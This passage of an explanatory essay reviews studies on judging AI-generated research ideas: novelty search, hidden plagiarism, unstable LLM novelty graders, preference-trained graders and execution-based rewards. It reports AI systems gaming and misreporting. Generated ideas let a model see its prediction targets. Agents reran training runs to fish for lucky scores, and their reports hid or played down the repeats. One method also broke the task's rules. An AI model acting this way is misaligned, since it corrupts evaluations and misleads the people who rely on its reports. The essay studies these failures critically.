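2. Search for each contribution separately. Describe what it does in several ways, including the terms used in neighbouring fields, because the output's own terms may be invented.
3. Compare the substance of each contribution with the closest earlier work, part by part, ignoring names and presentation.
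4. Record the databases, queries, cut-off date and closest works found, along with the reason for each verdict.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026) applies the first and third steps to the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. It extracts the central device from each result and classifies it, for example as a "new device" or a "combination". It classifies as new the device in a result on the ionization conjecture, which concerns how many extra electrons an atom can hold. That device draws conclusions from blurred observations of the electrons' positions. Another result shows that a fluid pushed by a suitable force can carry out any computation. *What the Machine Invented* traces that construction to known ideas from Moore and Bennett and a known way of moving boxes.

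For the answer about the dam, an invented search might produce this record:

| Contribution | Closest earlier work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen was close to zero in July | the county's published readings | known |
| Rotting algae used up the oxygen | studies of other lakes | known process, new place |
| The dam held back the flood that used to remove the algae | none found | apparently new |
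| Opening the gates each April would prevent a repeat | spring releases elsewhere that help fish to spawn | known method, new purpose |

"None found" is weak evidence that an idea is new if the search was only two queries to a database of journal articles, and much stronger evidence if someone has also read the county's engineering reports. With a record of the search, a second person can extend it instead of starting again. The cut-off date also matters, because an idea that was new when the model produced it may be in print a month later.

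### Borrowed ideas under new names

People who aren't looking for earlier sources often miss them. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language processing to assume that AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals, four that an earlier study had published as examples, and ten papers from a system called the AI Scientist. The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers part for part, and a 4 if a significant portion came from two or three earlier works without credit.

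The experts gave 18 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases (24%). They could not reach some of the other authors. One confirmed case was a proposal from the earlier study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which experts had rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. The proposal's "resonance graph" was the same object that the published paper called a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly items are connected. The original reviewers had not noticed, probably because they were scoring novelty and feasibility, not looking for a source.

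Telling experts to presume plagiarism may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the source papers lowered the score by two points or more. Experts also had limited time, so they may have missed other sources. The study included no human-written proposals, so it doesn't show whether models borrow more than people do. Its new proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The study does show that an expert's high novelty rating is weak evidence unless the expert has searched for earlier work.

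Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detection. They had GPT-4o reword 480 papers to disguise them, then tried to catch the copies.

| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and the source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The copy alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models recognised most copies when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding it. The researchers tested Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers, on 36 copies, and neither detected any.

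Suppose a quarter of a policy's ideas are borrowed, and a search catches 51% of those without rejecting any original ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 872 would pass, including 122 borrowed ones (14%). Borrowed ideas in real proposals are probably harder to catch, since the copies behind the 51% figure each came from a single paper. The system that generated the new proposals used a search of this kind as its last step, which in its original version discarded only about 1% of proposals. If a quarter of the remaining proposals were borrowed, the search caught about one borrowed proposal in 25.

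Developers can test their own search in the same way, by rewording known papers and counting how often it finds the original paper. They should also run it on ideas that experts have confirmed as new, because a search that labels every idea as old would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Why text distance rewards odd phrasing

A cheaper way to score novelty is to measure how far a text lies from earlier texts. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b* when they are treated as arrows:

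similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

novelty score = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier text

An embedding depends strongly on a text's words and subject matter, but may depend only a little on the logic of its claim. Suppose the engineer's forgotten report blames the dam. A plain restatement might have a similarity of 0.9 to the report and score 0.1 for novelty. The same claim reworded as "hydraulic gating of vernal detrital export" might have a similarity of 0.6 and score 0.4. A denial that the dam had any effect would contradict the report, but it would share nearly all of the report's words and might score only 0.05. Under GRPO, the obscure version would get the largest advantage of the three, and the policy would learn to invent terms.

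Measures based on word sequences have an even simpler version of this flaw, since replacing a word with a synonym creates a new sequence. Schopf and Färber note that these measures fail to recognize paraphrases, and that embeddings capture more of the meaning but still compare texts at the surface.

A large survey supports their doubts. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists rated hypotheses that AI models had written about puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The researchers then took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which the same scientist had rated one above the other. On novelty, rare word sequences, embedding distance and the text's improbability under a language model each matched the scientist's choice about as often as chance. Near-identical texts probably don't explain this, because the researchers had chosen hypotheses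 for each paper that differed in meaning. Distance may, as they point out, measure something real that isn't what scientists mean by novelty, but it is still a poor substitute for scientists' judgement.

### Graders that change their verdicts

Graders can in principle judge an idea's novelty regardless of its wording. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how much graders' verdicts on novelty depend on how developers set up the graders. The team took ideas with known labels from the public reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference.

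A model extracted every passage in which a reviewer praised or disputed a paper's originality. An expert checked 50 passages and agreed with the model's labels for 94% of them. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, the conference accepted it, and its ratings were in the top tenth for its research area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. The researchers used each paper's abstract as the idea but removed the results, since a model proposing an idea would have no results to report.

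The researchers also wanted to test graders on AI-generated ideas, which had no reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each idea in a single attempt, given only the name of a research area and no access to the literature. The researchers assumed that every such idea was less novel than every paper in the novel group. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from a model. The pairs included 25 that the best grader had got wrong, where the assumption was most likely to fail. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the generated ideas novel. The check took about five hours. It suggests that the assumption is unlikely to be wrong for many pairs, but it relies on one person's judgement and covers only one fairly old model.

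Six models graded ideas for novelty. In some tests they judged whether a single idea was novel, and in others they picked the more novel of two. The researchers started from one reference set-up and changed one choice at a time. To reduce chance variation, the reference set-up used the majority of three verdicts for each single idea and of six for each pair, three with the ideas in each order.

A small change in the question caused the largest swing in results. In one version, the instructions stated that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not. Another version left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. On pairs with a generated idea, this change lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. The model's verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs.

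That instability doesn't depend on the labels, so the assumption about generated ideas affects the accuracy figures but not the count of changed verdicts. If two versions of the instructions lead to different verdicts on the same pair, at most one verdict can be right, whichever idea is more novel. Differences in style between human and generated text don't explain the instability. When the researchers rewrote all the ideas in one format, some changes to the instructions still reversed more than two thirds of the verdicts.

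The same change often helped one grader and harmed another. The next table shows scores for single ideas, about half of them generated, as macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision, the share of ideas given the label that deserve it, with recall, the share of ideas deserving the label that get it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average over the labels, here multiplied by 100.

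| Grader | Reference | No warning against trivial ideas | No definition of novelty | Five related abstracts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 67.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 82.4 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 92.5 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 64.6 | 72.5 |

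Giving graders related papers raised their accuracy by at most 16 points across the whole study and sometimes lowered it. In one case, a grader called an idea novel for joining two concepts, then dismissed it as a "direct combination of existing ingredients" after receiving a paper on each concept. The disagreement about whether combinations count as novel can therefore occur within a single grader. In another case, a grader changed its verdict on an unoriginal idea to "novel" because the supplied papers did not contain it.

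A stronger search didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard search and cost ten times as much. Reducing the graders' reasoning effort lowered scores by at most seven points, and some graders scored higher with less effort. Two systems built to judge novelty scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt.

Sternlicht and colleagues also compared ideas from stronger and weaker generators in the same family. Changing only the grader's instructions reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average, and moved the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 points. A claimed improvement in novelty could therefore come entirely from the choice of prompt. The papers labelled novel were also highly rated and the others poorly rated, so a grader could do well by recognising good papers rather than novel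 ones. The labels also leave out new ideas that reviewers disliked, and Boudreau and colleagues found signs that reviewers mark down the most novel work.

A developer could grade each pair under several reasonable prompts and give no reward when the verdicts differ. This would filter out unstable verdicts, but it would take several times as much compute, and errors common to all the prompts would remain.

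### The medium-novelty habit and an attempted repair

Graders do no better when they have to rate how novel an idea is. Schopf and Färber built RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave separate scores for novelty. They kept papers whose reviewers' novelty scores differed by no more than one point, and converted the average score to a scale from 1 to 5. Each idea comes with about 25 related papers, so graders don't have to search for papers to compare it with.

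The related papers all come from the submission's own citations, and the researchers removed ideas if a reviewer's argument relied on any other paper. The benchmark therefore probably contains few cases in which the authors overlooked an earlier paper that already had their idea, and those cases matter most for a search.

*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six leading models on the 277 test ideas. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had a macro-F1 of 17.1. Guessing at random, with each score used as often as it really occurs, would get about 20 on average. The models' scores were off by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, while answering 3 every time would be off by 0.86. Nearly all the models chose 3 or 4 for most ideas, and five of the six never correctly identified an idea that deserved a 1 or a 5.

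Their written reasons were much better than their scores, covering 61% to 80% of the points in the reviewers' explanations. Part of this match may be artificial, because a language model had merged the reviewers' comments into one explanation and another model judged the overlap. Schopf and colleagues concluded that the models know more about an idea's novelty than their final scores reveal, and tried to read the score from inside the model:

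1. The model reasons about the idea's novelty in words, without giving a number.
2. At the last word of the reasoning, a program records the model's internal numbers. A simple statistical classifier, trained on 1,104 ideas with known scores, predicts the score from them.
3. The program adds this prediction to the text, and the model writes its explanation to fit.

On nine openly available models, this method raised macro-F1 by an average of 22.3% over the best alternative for each model, and the predictions used more of the scale. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning, so access to labelled examples doesn't explain all of the gain. But the highest score was 25.2, only about five points above random guessing. The researchers also compared several points in the reasoning on the same test ideas, and the last word gave the best or nearly the best result for most models. Each model's average score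 across all the points tried during the reasoning was between 18.7 and 21.1, no better than guessing, so some of the improvement may come from picking the best point after seeing the results. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, and it is not yet accurate enough to supply a reward.

### When a correct new result explains little

An output can pass every test of correctness and novelty without giving an expert any insight. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an OpenAI proof that starts where one of Yuen's papers left off and goes beyond the limits of that paper's strategy. Checking the calculations might take an afternoon, but the accompanying document makes "a leap of intuition" to the key step, and Yuen could not see why anyone would have thought of trying it or what else the technique could prove.

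Insight here means what a competent reader can explain or do after reading the output. It is harder to turn into a reward than novelty. Researchers have instead studied which ideas experts prefer, what kinds of ideas experts produce and which direction they would take next. All three are often called research taste.

### A grader trained on scientists' preferences

Bao and colleagues invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to take a survey. Each participant rated five AI-generated hypotheses about their own paper for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

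They paired the rated hypotheses and trained Qwen3-14B to give the preferred one in each pair a higher score. The loss resembled the one Fein and colleagues used for stories, but added a margin that grew with the difference between the two ratings. For example, the required gap in scores was larger for hypotheses rated 9 and 2 than for hypotheses rated 6 and 5.

On pairs held back from training, the grader for biology matched the scientist's preference 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The best general-purpose grader trained on human preferences scored 49% on novelty. Untrained models that compared the two hypotheses directly did somewhat better, at 53% to 61% across the three qualities, but their choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question.

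Bao and colleagues point out that their grader matches human preferences more often than conference reviewers agree with each other, which they measured at 61%. This comparison favors the grader, because the 61% is how often two different people prefer the same one of two papers. The grader had the easier task of predicting which of two hypotheses a single person had rated higher.

Developers also have to choose which rating to train on. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and how probable a hypothesis seemed affected their willingness more than twice as much as its novelty did. A policy trained on willingness ratings would tend to produce safe, familiar hypotheses. A grader trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis 41% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance, so one rating can't replace another.

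None of the four ratings measures whether a hypothesis explains anything. "Fish deaths rise when oxygen falls below a certain level" could be new for a particular lake, testable and probably true, without explaining why the oxygen fell. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI and rated them without testing them.

### Human and model ideas from the same reading

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked at collections of ideas instead of single ones. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked each to propose an idea. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the human and model ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used, with seven categories for each.

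Only 12.1% of the human ideas set out to connect separate areas of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of each model's ideas. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. The researchers summarised the gap with the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over categories of |human share − model share|

A distance of 0 means that two collections have the same mix of categories, and a distance of 1 means that they share no categories. For the kinds of gap, the distances ranged from 0.35 to 0.52, so at least a third of each model's ideas would have to change category to match the human mix.

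Part of this difference may come from the task. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across the supplied papers, which invites them to connect those papers. The human ideas had also survived experiments and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. But the survey by Bao and colleagues found that models' ideas were also narrow in a different setting. Models rarely proposed that an expected effect was absent, and in 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed this, no model did.

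The comparison measures how varied the ideas are, but not how good they are. A model could match the human mix with worthless ideas in every category, and an excellent synthesis would still count towards the surplus. The method is most useful for detecting problems during training. If the share of ideas that connect two existing methods climbs from 30% to 70%, the policy has probably found a formula that its grader scores highly, even if each idea looks reasonable alone.

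### Choosing what to do next

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested eight models on choosing a project's next step, which researchers do before they have anything to measure. Each model read the project's goal and its results so far, then chose between two next steps, one from the future-work section of the project's own paper and the other from a similar paper. The test used 80 such pairs from 19 machine learning papers, and each model saw every pair in both orders.

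The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random answers. They chose the other direction both times in 15% to 36.2% of pairs, and in the rest their answer changed with the order. When they preferred the other direction, 67% to 80% of those preferences survived changes to the prompt. In some of these cases, the models favoured larger scale or broader application.

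Ten people tried 23 of the pairs and picked the authors' direction in 61% of their answers, excluding answers where they declined to choose. Each person saw only one order. A model whose answer changes with the order picks the authors' direction in one of the two orders, so the models' figures for a single order would be between 54% and 76%. The people and the models answered different sets of pairs, but there is no evidence here that people agree with the authors much more than models do.

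Trehan and Chopra do not treat the direction listed by a project's authors as the correct answer, and a reward based on it could be exploited by matching text. In 80% of the pairs, the authors' direction was the one whose text was more similar to the project description. A program that always picked the more similar text would therefore have agreed with the authors more often than any of the eight models did, without judging which direction was better. Authors may also list a direction because it is convenient or because a reviewer asked for it. Nobody carried out both directions to see which led further.

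### Asking readers to use the idea

A more direct test of insight would follow from its definition. One group of competent readers would study the earlier work on a problem, and a second group would study both that work and the model's output. Both groups would then explain unfamiliar cases or solve related problems. If the second group did better, the output would have given them something the earlier work had not. In the lake example, the groups might judge which of five other lakes below new dams are likely to lose their fish.

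The test would take too much of readers' time to serve as a training reward. With 20 readers in each group and an afternoon for each reader, testing one output would take 20 working days. But it could serve as the trusted evaluation for a small sample, and show whether a grader of insight that takes less time gives high scores to outputs that people can use or only to ones that sound profound.

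## Carry ideas out and score the results

Most of the raters and graders who judged research ideas in the last two sections were predicting the results of work that nobody had done. Carrying out the ideas lets us measure the results instead, but it takes far more resources, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the predictions are wrong.

### The same ideas before and after

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took 43 ideas about prompting language models from their earlier comparison of AI and human proposals. Experts had written 19 of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the other 24.

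1. Each of 43 researchers named the topics they preferred. The team then randomly assigned them an idea from those topics, without revealing whether a person or a model had written it.
2. The researcher had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the method itself. They spent 103 hours on average.
3. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews.

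Both studies used scales from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before → after | Change | AI ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four scales before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every scale, but the final human lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It is significant on three scales when each review counts separately, though several reviews of one project are not independent evidence. The study therefore leaves open whether the human ideas were better.

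The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work, or wrote that its value depended entirely on the experiments. Afterwards, nearly all discussed how well it had worked, and many noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out to be little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

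The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change what earlier papers contain. Reviewers may have found it easier to recognise earlier work in a finished paper, or poor results may have lowered their opinion of everything else.

For training, how individual ideas rank matters more than the averages, because GRPO compares each idea's score with the others in its group. Among the AI ideas, scores before and after execution correlated at −0.02 for novelty, −0.32 for excitement, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 overall. Among the human ideas, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. These figures are imprecise because the samples are small. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54. Experts' ratings of a proposal may therefore help predict its results, but this study provides no evidence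 that they do.

### Executors, dropouts and luck

The gap does not seem to be the result of weaker researchers happening to receive the AI ideas. The people who carried out AI ideas had published a median of 11 papers, compared with 5 for the other group, and knew their topics slightly better. However, they spent less time on average, 94 hours compared with 113, either because they put in less effort or because the AI ideas took less work. Reviewers gave both groups' code the same average score and found their projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

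Changes to the ideas explain only a little of the gap. Executors made about three changes per idea in both groups, but for six AI ideas they replaced a planned human evaluation with automatic grading to save time and money. The first reviewers had been excited about one of these ideas partly because it included ratings from native speakers. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang left out these six ideas, scores for the remaining AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

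Dropouts could have biased the results. Of the 66 people who joined, 23 did not finish. One had an idea too vague to carry out, and the rest left for personal reasons. If people were quicker to abandon human ideas that were going badly, the remaining human ideas would look better than they should. There is no evidence of this in the study, but losing so many participants weakens the random assignment.

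Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large (the corrected p-values range from 0.001 to 0.025). Regression to the mean may explain some of the fall, because high first scores are partly luck, but it is unlikely to account for drops of nearly two points. The size of the gap may well differ for current models, or for ideas that involve more than prompting.

Excluding computing costs, each project cost about $2,660 for the researcher's time and completion bonus, plus $210 for reviews. At that price, scoring the 96,000 outputs of the training run in the earlier cost estimate would cost about $275 million.

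### Experiments without people

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a three-part system that automatically carries out written ideas and scores the results.

1. The implementer is a language model that receives the idea and some existing code. It writes ten alternative sets of changes and can revise each one twice if it doesn't fit the code. The first set that fits goes forward.
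2. The scheduler finds free processors for the experiment.
3. The worker runs the experiment and records the result.

The first step establishes that the changes fit the code, but not that they carry out the idea as its author meant it.

The researchers set up two tasks. The first was to pretrain a small language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in less time. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. During the search, every run lasted 25 minutes so that slow ideas did not delay the others, and the reward was 1 ÷ loss. The second task was to improve on GRPO for training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. The reward was the highest accuracy the model reached on a separate set of problems within a time limit.

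An execution score is a kind of program check, so it can have the same loopholes. During development of the pretraining task, several ideas changed the small model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. In response, the researchers froze the settings of the final test and made the model predict one token at a time. For the mathematics task, they kept the test code in a separate file that the implementer could neither read nor change.

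They then used the system to guide a search. In each round, a model proposed 50 ideas for the mathematics task or 80 for pretraining, after seeing earlier ideas and their results. At first, about half of the new ideas combined earlier ones that had beaten the starting method, and the rest had to be different from anything tried before. The share of combinations grew in later rounds. Ten rounds produced these results:

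| Task | Starting method | Best from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for mathematics is the best from students given the same assignment in a Stanford course. The human result for pretraining comes from a public contest, as it stood in December 2025. AI systems have since improved on such tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a large automated search that beat the human baseline on the same kind of pretraining problem.

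The winning mathematics idea was fairly simple. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a plainer formula, without GRPO's limits on how far each update can go, worked better on this task, and then tuned the settings. It reached 69.4% in the second round and did not improve after that. Of the three models that Si, Yang and colleagues tried, only Claude Opus 4.5 clearly kept improving with more rounds.

The search also selected the best of several hundred ideas using the same problems on which its accuracy was reported, which inflates that accuracy. A gain of 21 points is too large to be mostly luck, but the researchers did not test whether the winning ideas would work on larger models or other data.

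### Training on the results

Si, Yang and colleagues also used the execution scores as a reward to train a model that proposes ideas, Qwen3-30B, with GRPO, whereas search leaves the proposing model unchanged. Each group contained 256 ideas for the mathematics task or 128 for pretraining, and an idea whose code failed to run received a reward of 0.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on mathematics, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on pretraining. But the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement on either task, which matters because one excellent idea is usually worth more to research than many acceptable ones.

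The policy had learned to favor safe ideas, which raises the average score without raising the maximum. In the first round of the pretraining task, 51 of the 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, either replacing one standard component with another or averaging successive versions of the model. By the end, 119 of 128 were. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were more likely to fail when run, probably because they were more complicated, and the policy's reasoning became much shorter.

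The unmodified code had a loss of 3.255, equal to a reward of 0.307. If every successful run had matched it, an average reward of 0.194 would mean that 63% of runs succeeded, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did. The whole increase could therefore come from fewer failed runs rather than better ideas.

The researchers briefly tried three remedies: showing the policy earlier results, rewarding longer outputs, and penalising ideas similar to those of the previous round. The length reward preserved length and the similarity penalty preserved variety, but none of the three remedies clearly raised the execution reward.

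Other training methods can raise the best result. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a method from January 2026 that keeps training a model while it works on a single problem. The method produced a version of a program used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This version was more than 15% better than the best human ones. The engineers who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human strategies but was better executed. Problems like this suit execution rewards because speed is easy to measure and one very fast program is enough.

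### Harder research questions

In two tests from 2026, models had to do more of the research themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first, InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. The models had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention they had never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

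On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method. But it made training much slower, and part of its gain came from something the rules didn't allow. Without that part, and at similar training times, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' reports were misleading. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and some of these are described in Fable 5's records as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's report omitted the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average. A developer who uses execution as a reward should therefore rerun the final method a fixed number of times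 and ignore the score the model reports.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match the SDPO paper's result, even though their training data probably included the paper. Astra came closest by rebuilding part of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several failed experiments. An automated reward can therefore give a poor score to an idea already known to work, even when a leading model carries it out.

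Kirgis and colleagues tested questions for which no single number measures success. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an agent (a system that works through a long task by itself) running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and processors for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), one paper received a 2 and the other a 1.

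The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed faults in their computing setup, although nine of eleven colleagues asked beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. They were much worse at choosing experiments. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, and even similar to their own early ones, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and soon dropped them. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

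The agents could also ask another copy of the model to review their drafts. The copy never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the faults the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both papers were poor, so the test cannot show whether the reviewing model would have recognised a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw mostly the same failures. Two projects are still a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no inflated results, perhaps because their agents had no single score to raise.

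AI may still contribute substantially to research despite the results of these two tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), whose title refers to recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI, summarises a November report on Anthropic by the evaluator METR. METR estimates that the company's AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This is compatible with the test results if models help most with engineering and with problems that have a clear score, while people still choose which experiments to run.

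### What a failed run shows

A run can fail because the idea is wrong, but also because the code crashed, the implementer misunderstood the idea, or the experiment was too small to detect an improvement. The model that carries out the ideas can make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 84% of the runs when it carried out its own ideas for the mathematics task, while GPT-5 finished only 42% with the same ideas. At least 42 of every 100 ideas therefore failed with GPT-5 even though they could have run.

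Suppose one idea in ten would improve on the existing method, the executor implements 60% of ideas correctly, and a correct experiment detects a real improvement 80% of the time. If a faulty implementation always fails, a working idea succeeds 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8). Suppose also that an idea that doesn't work appears to succeed 5% of the time, by chance.

| Out of 1,000 ideas | Run succeeds | Run fails | Total |
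|---|---|---|---|
| Idea works | 48 | 52 | 100 |
| Idea does not work | 45 | 855 | 900 |

A failed run lowers the chance that the idea works from 10% to 5.7% (52 ÷ 907), and a successful run raises it to 52% (48 ÷ 93), so neither result is conclusive. If the executor implemented 95% of ideas correctly, a failure would lower the chance to 2.7%. Repeating a failed run helps only if something changes, because the same executor may well make the same mistake again.

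A failed experiment is more informative if it also measures the intermediate steps. Suppose the county in the invented lake case opens the dam's gates for a week in April, and the fish die again in July. If the water carried away the dead algae and the oxygen still ran out, the explanation is probably wrong. If the algae stayed on the lake bed, the flood was too weak and the explanation is still untested.

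One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied drew too broad a conclusion from its failed experiments. It was looking for a way to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. It tried several signals from inside the model, none of which helped, and then argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". A few failed attempts are evidence against the signals the agent tried, but only weak evidence against the many others it didn't.

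Developers who train on execution results should record crashes, unfaithful implementations and fair tests with bad results as separate outcomes. Si, Yang and colleagues gave every crashed run a reward of 0, while code that improved nothing got 0.307. A promising idea that was too complicated for the implementer to code therefore got less reward than an idea that had no effect. Retrying crashed ideas with a second implementer would recover some of them but take more computing.

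### Choosing which ideas to run

If ideas take a lot of resources to carry out, the obvious plan is to rank them with a lightweight grader and run only the best. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) shows how far down the ranking to go when the aim is to find one success using as few resources as possible.

total cost = (cost of producing and scoring an idea × ideas produced) + (cost of a test × ideas tested)

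Suppose producing and scoring an idea costs $2 and testing it costs $100. One idea in ten gets a high score, and 20% of those succeed when tested. Three in ten get a medium score, and 5% of those succeed. The other six in ten get a low score, and 1% of those succeed.

| Ideas tested | Cost per idea produced | Successes per idea produced | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $102 | 0.041 | $2,488 |
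| High and middling | $42 | 0.035 | $1,200 |
| High only | $12 | 0.020 | $600 |

Testing only the high-scoring ideas is cheapest here. In general, the best rule is to test an idea if its chance of success, h, is above a break-even value t, which solves

test cost × average of max(h − t, 0) = t × cost of producing and scoring an idea

The lowest possible expected cost of a success is then the test cost divided by t. In the example, 100 × 0.1 × (0.2 − t) = 2t, so t is one sixth and the expected cost of a success is $600. The rule makes sense because a success saves the developer the $600 expected cost of continuing to search, and a one-in-six chance of saving $600 is worth exactly the $100 that the test costs.

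The break-even value falls when ideas are expensive to produce. If each idea cost $50, testing only the high-scoring ones would cost $3,000 per success. Testing the middling ones as well would lower that to $2,571, so discarding them would be wasteful.

In practice, nobody knows these chances in advance, so Dughmi and colleagues propose a method that starts with a small budget, always tests the highest-ranked ideas that remain, and roughly doubles the budget each time it finds nothing. They prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times the lowest possible, which is a loose guarantee. In experiments, the method solved every problem for which the model had produced a correct answer. It cost 2.9 times less on competition mathematics and 5.5 times less on programming than the lowest-cost fixed plan that solved the same problems.

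Those tasks have reliable tests, and the proof assumes that ideas with higher scores are at least as likely to succeed. This may not hold for research ideas, since Si, Hashimoto and Yang found near-zero correlations. If the scores in the example were unrelated to success, every idea would have a 4.1% chance of succeeding. Testing only the top tenth would then cost $2,927 per success, more than testing every idea.

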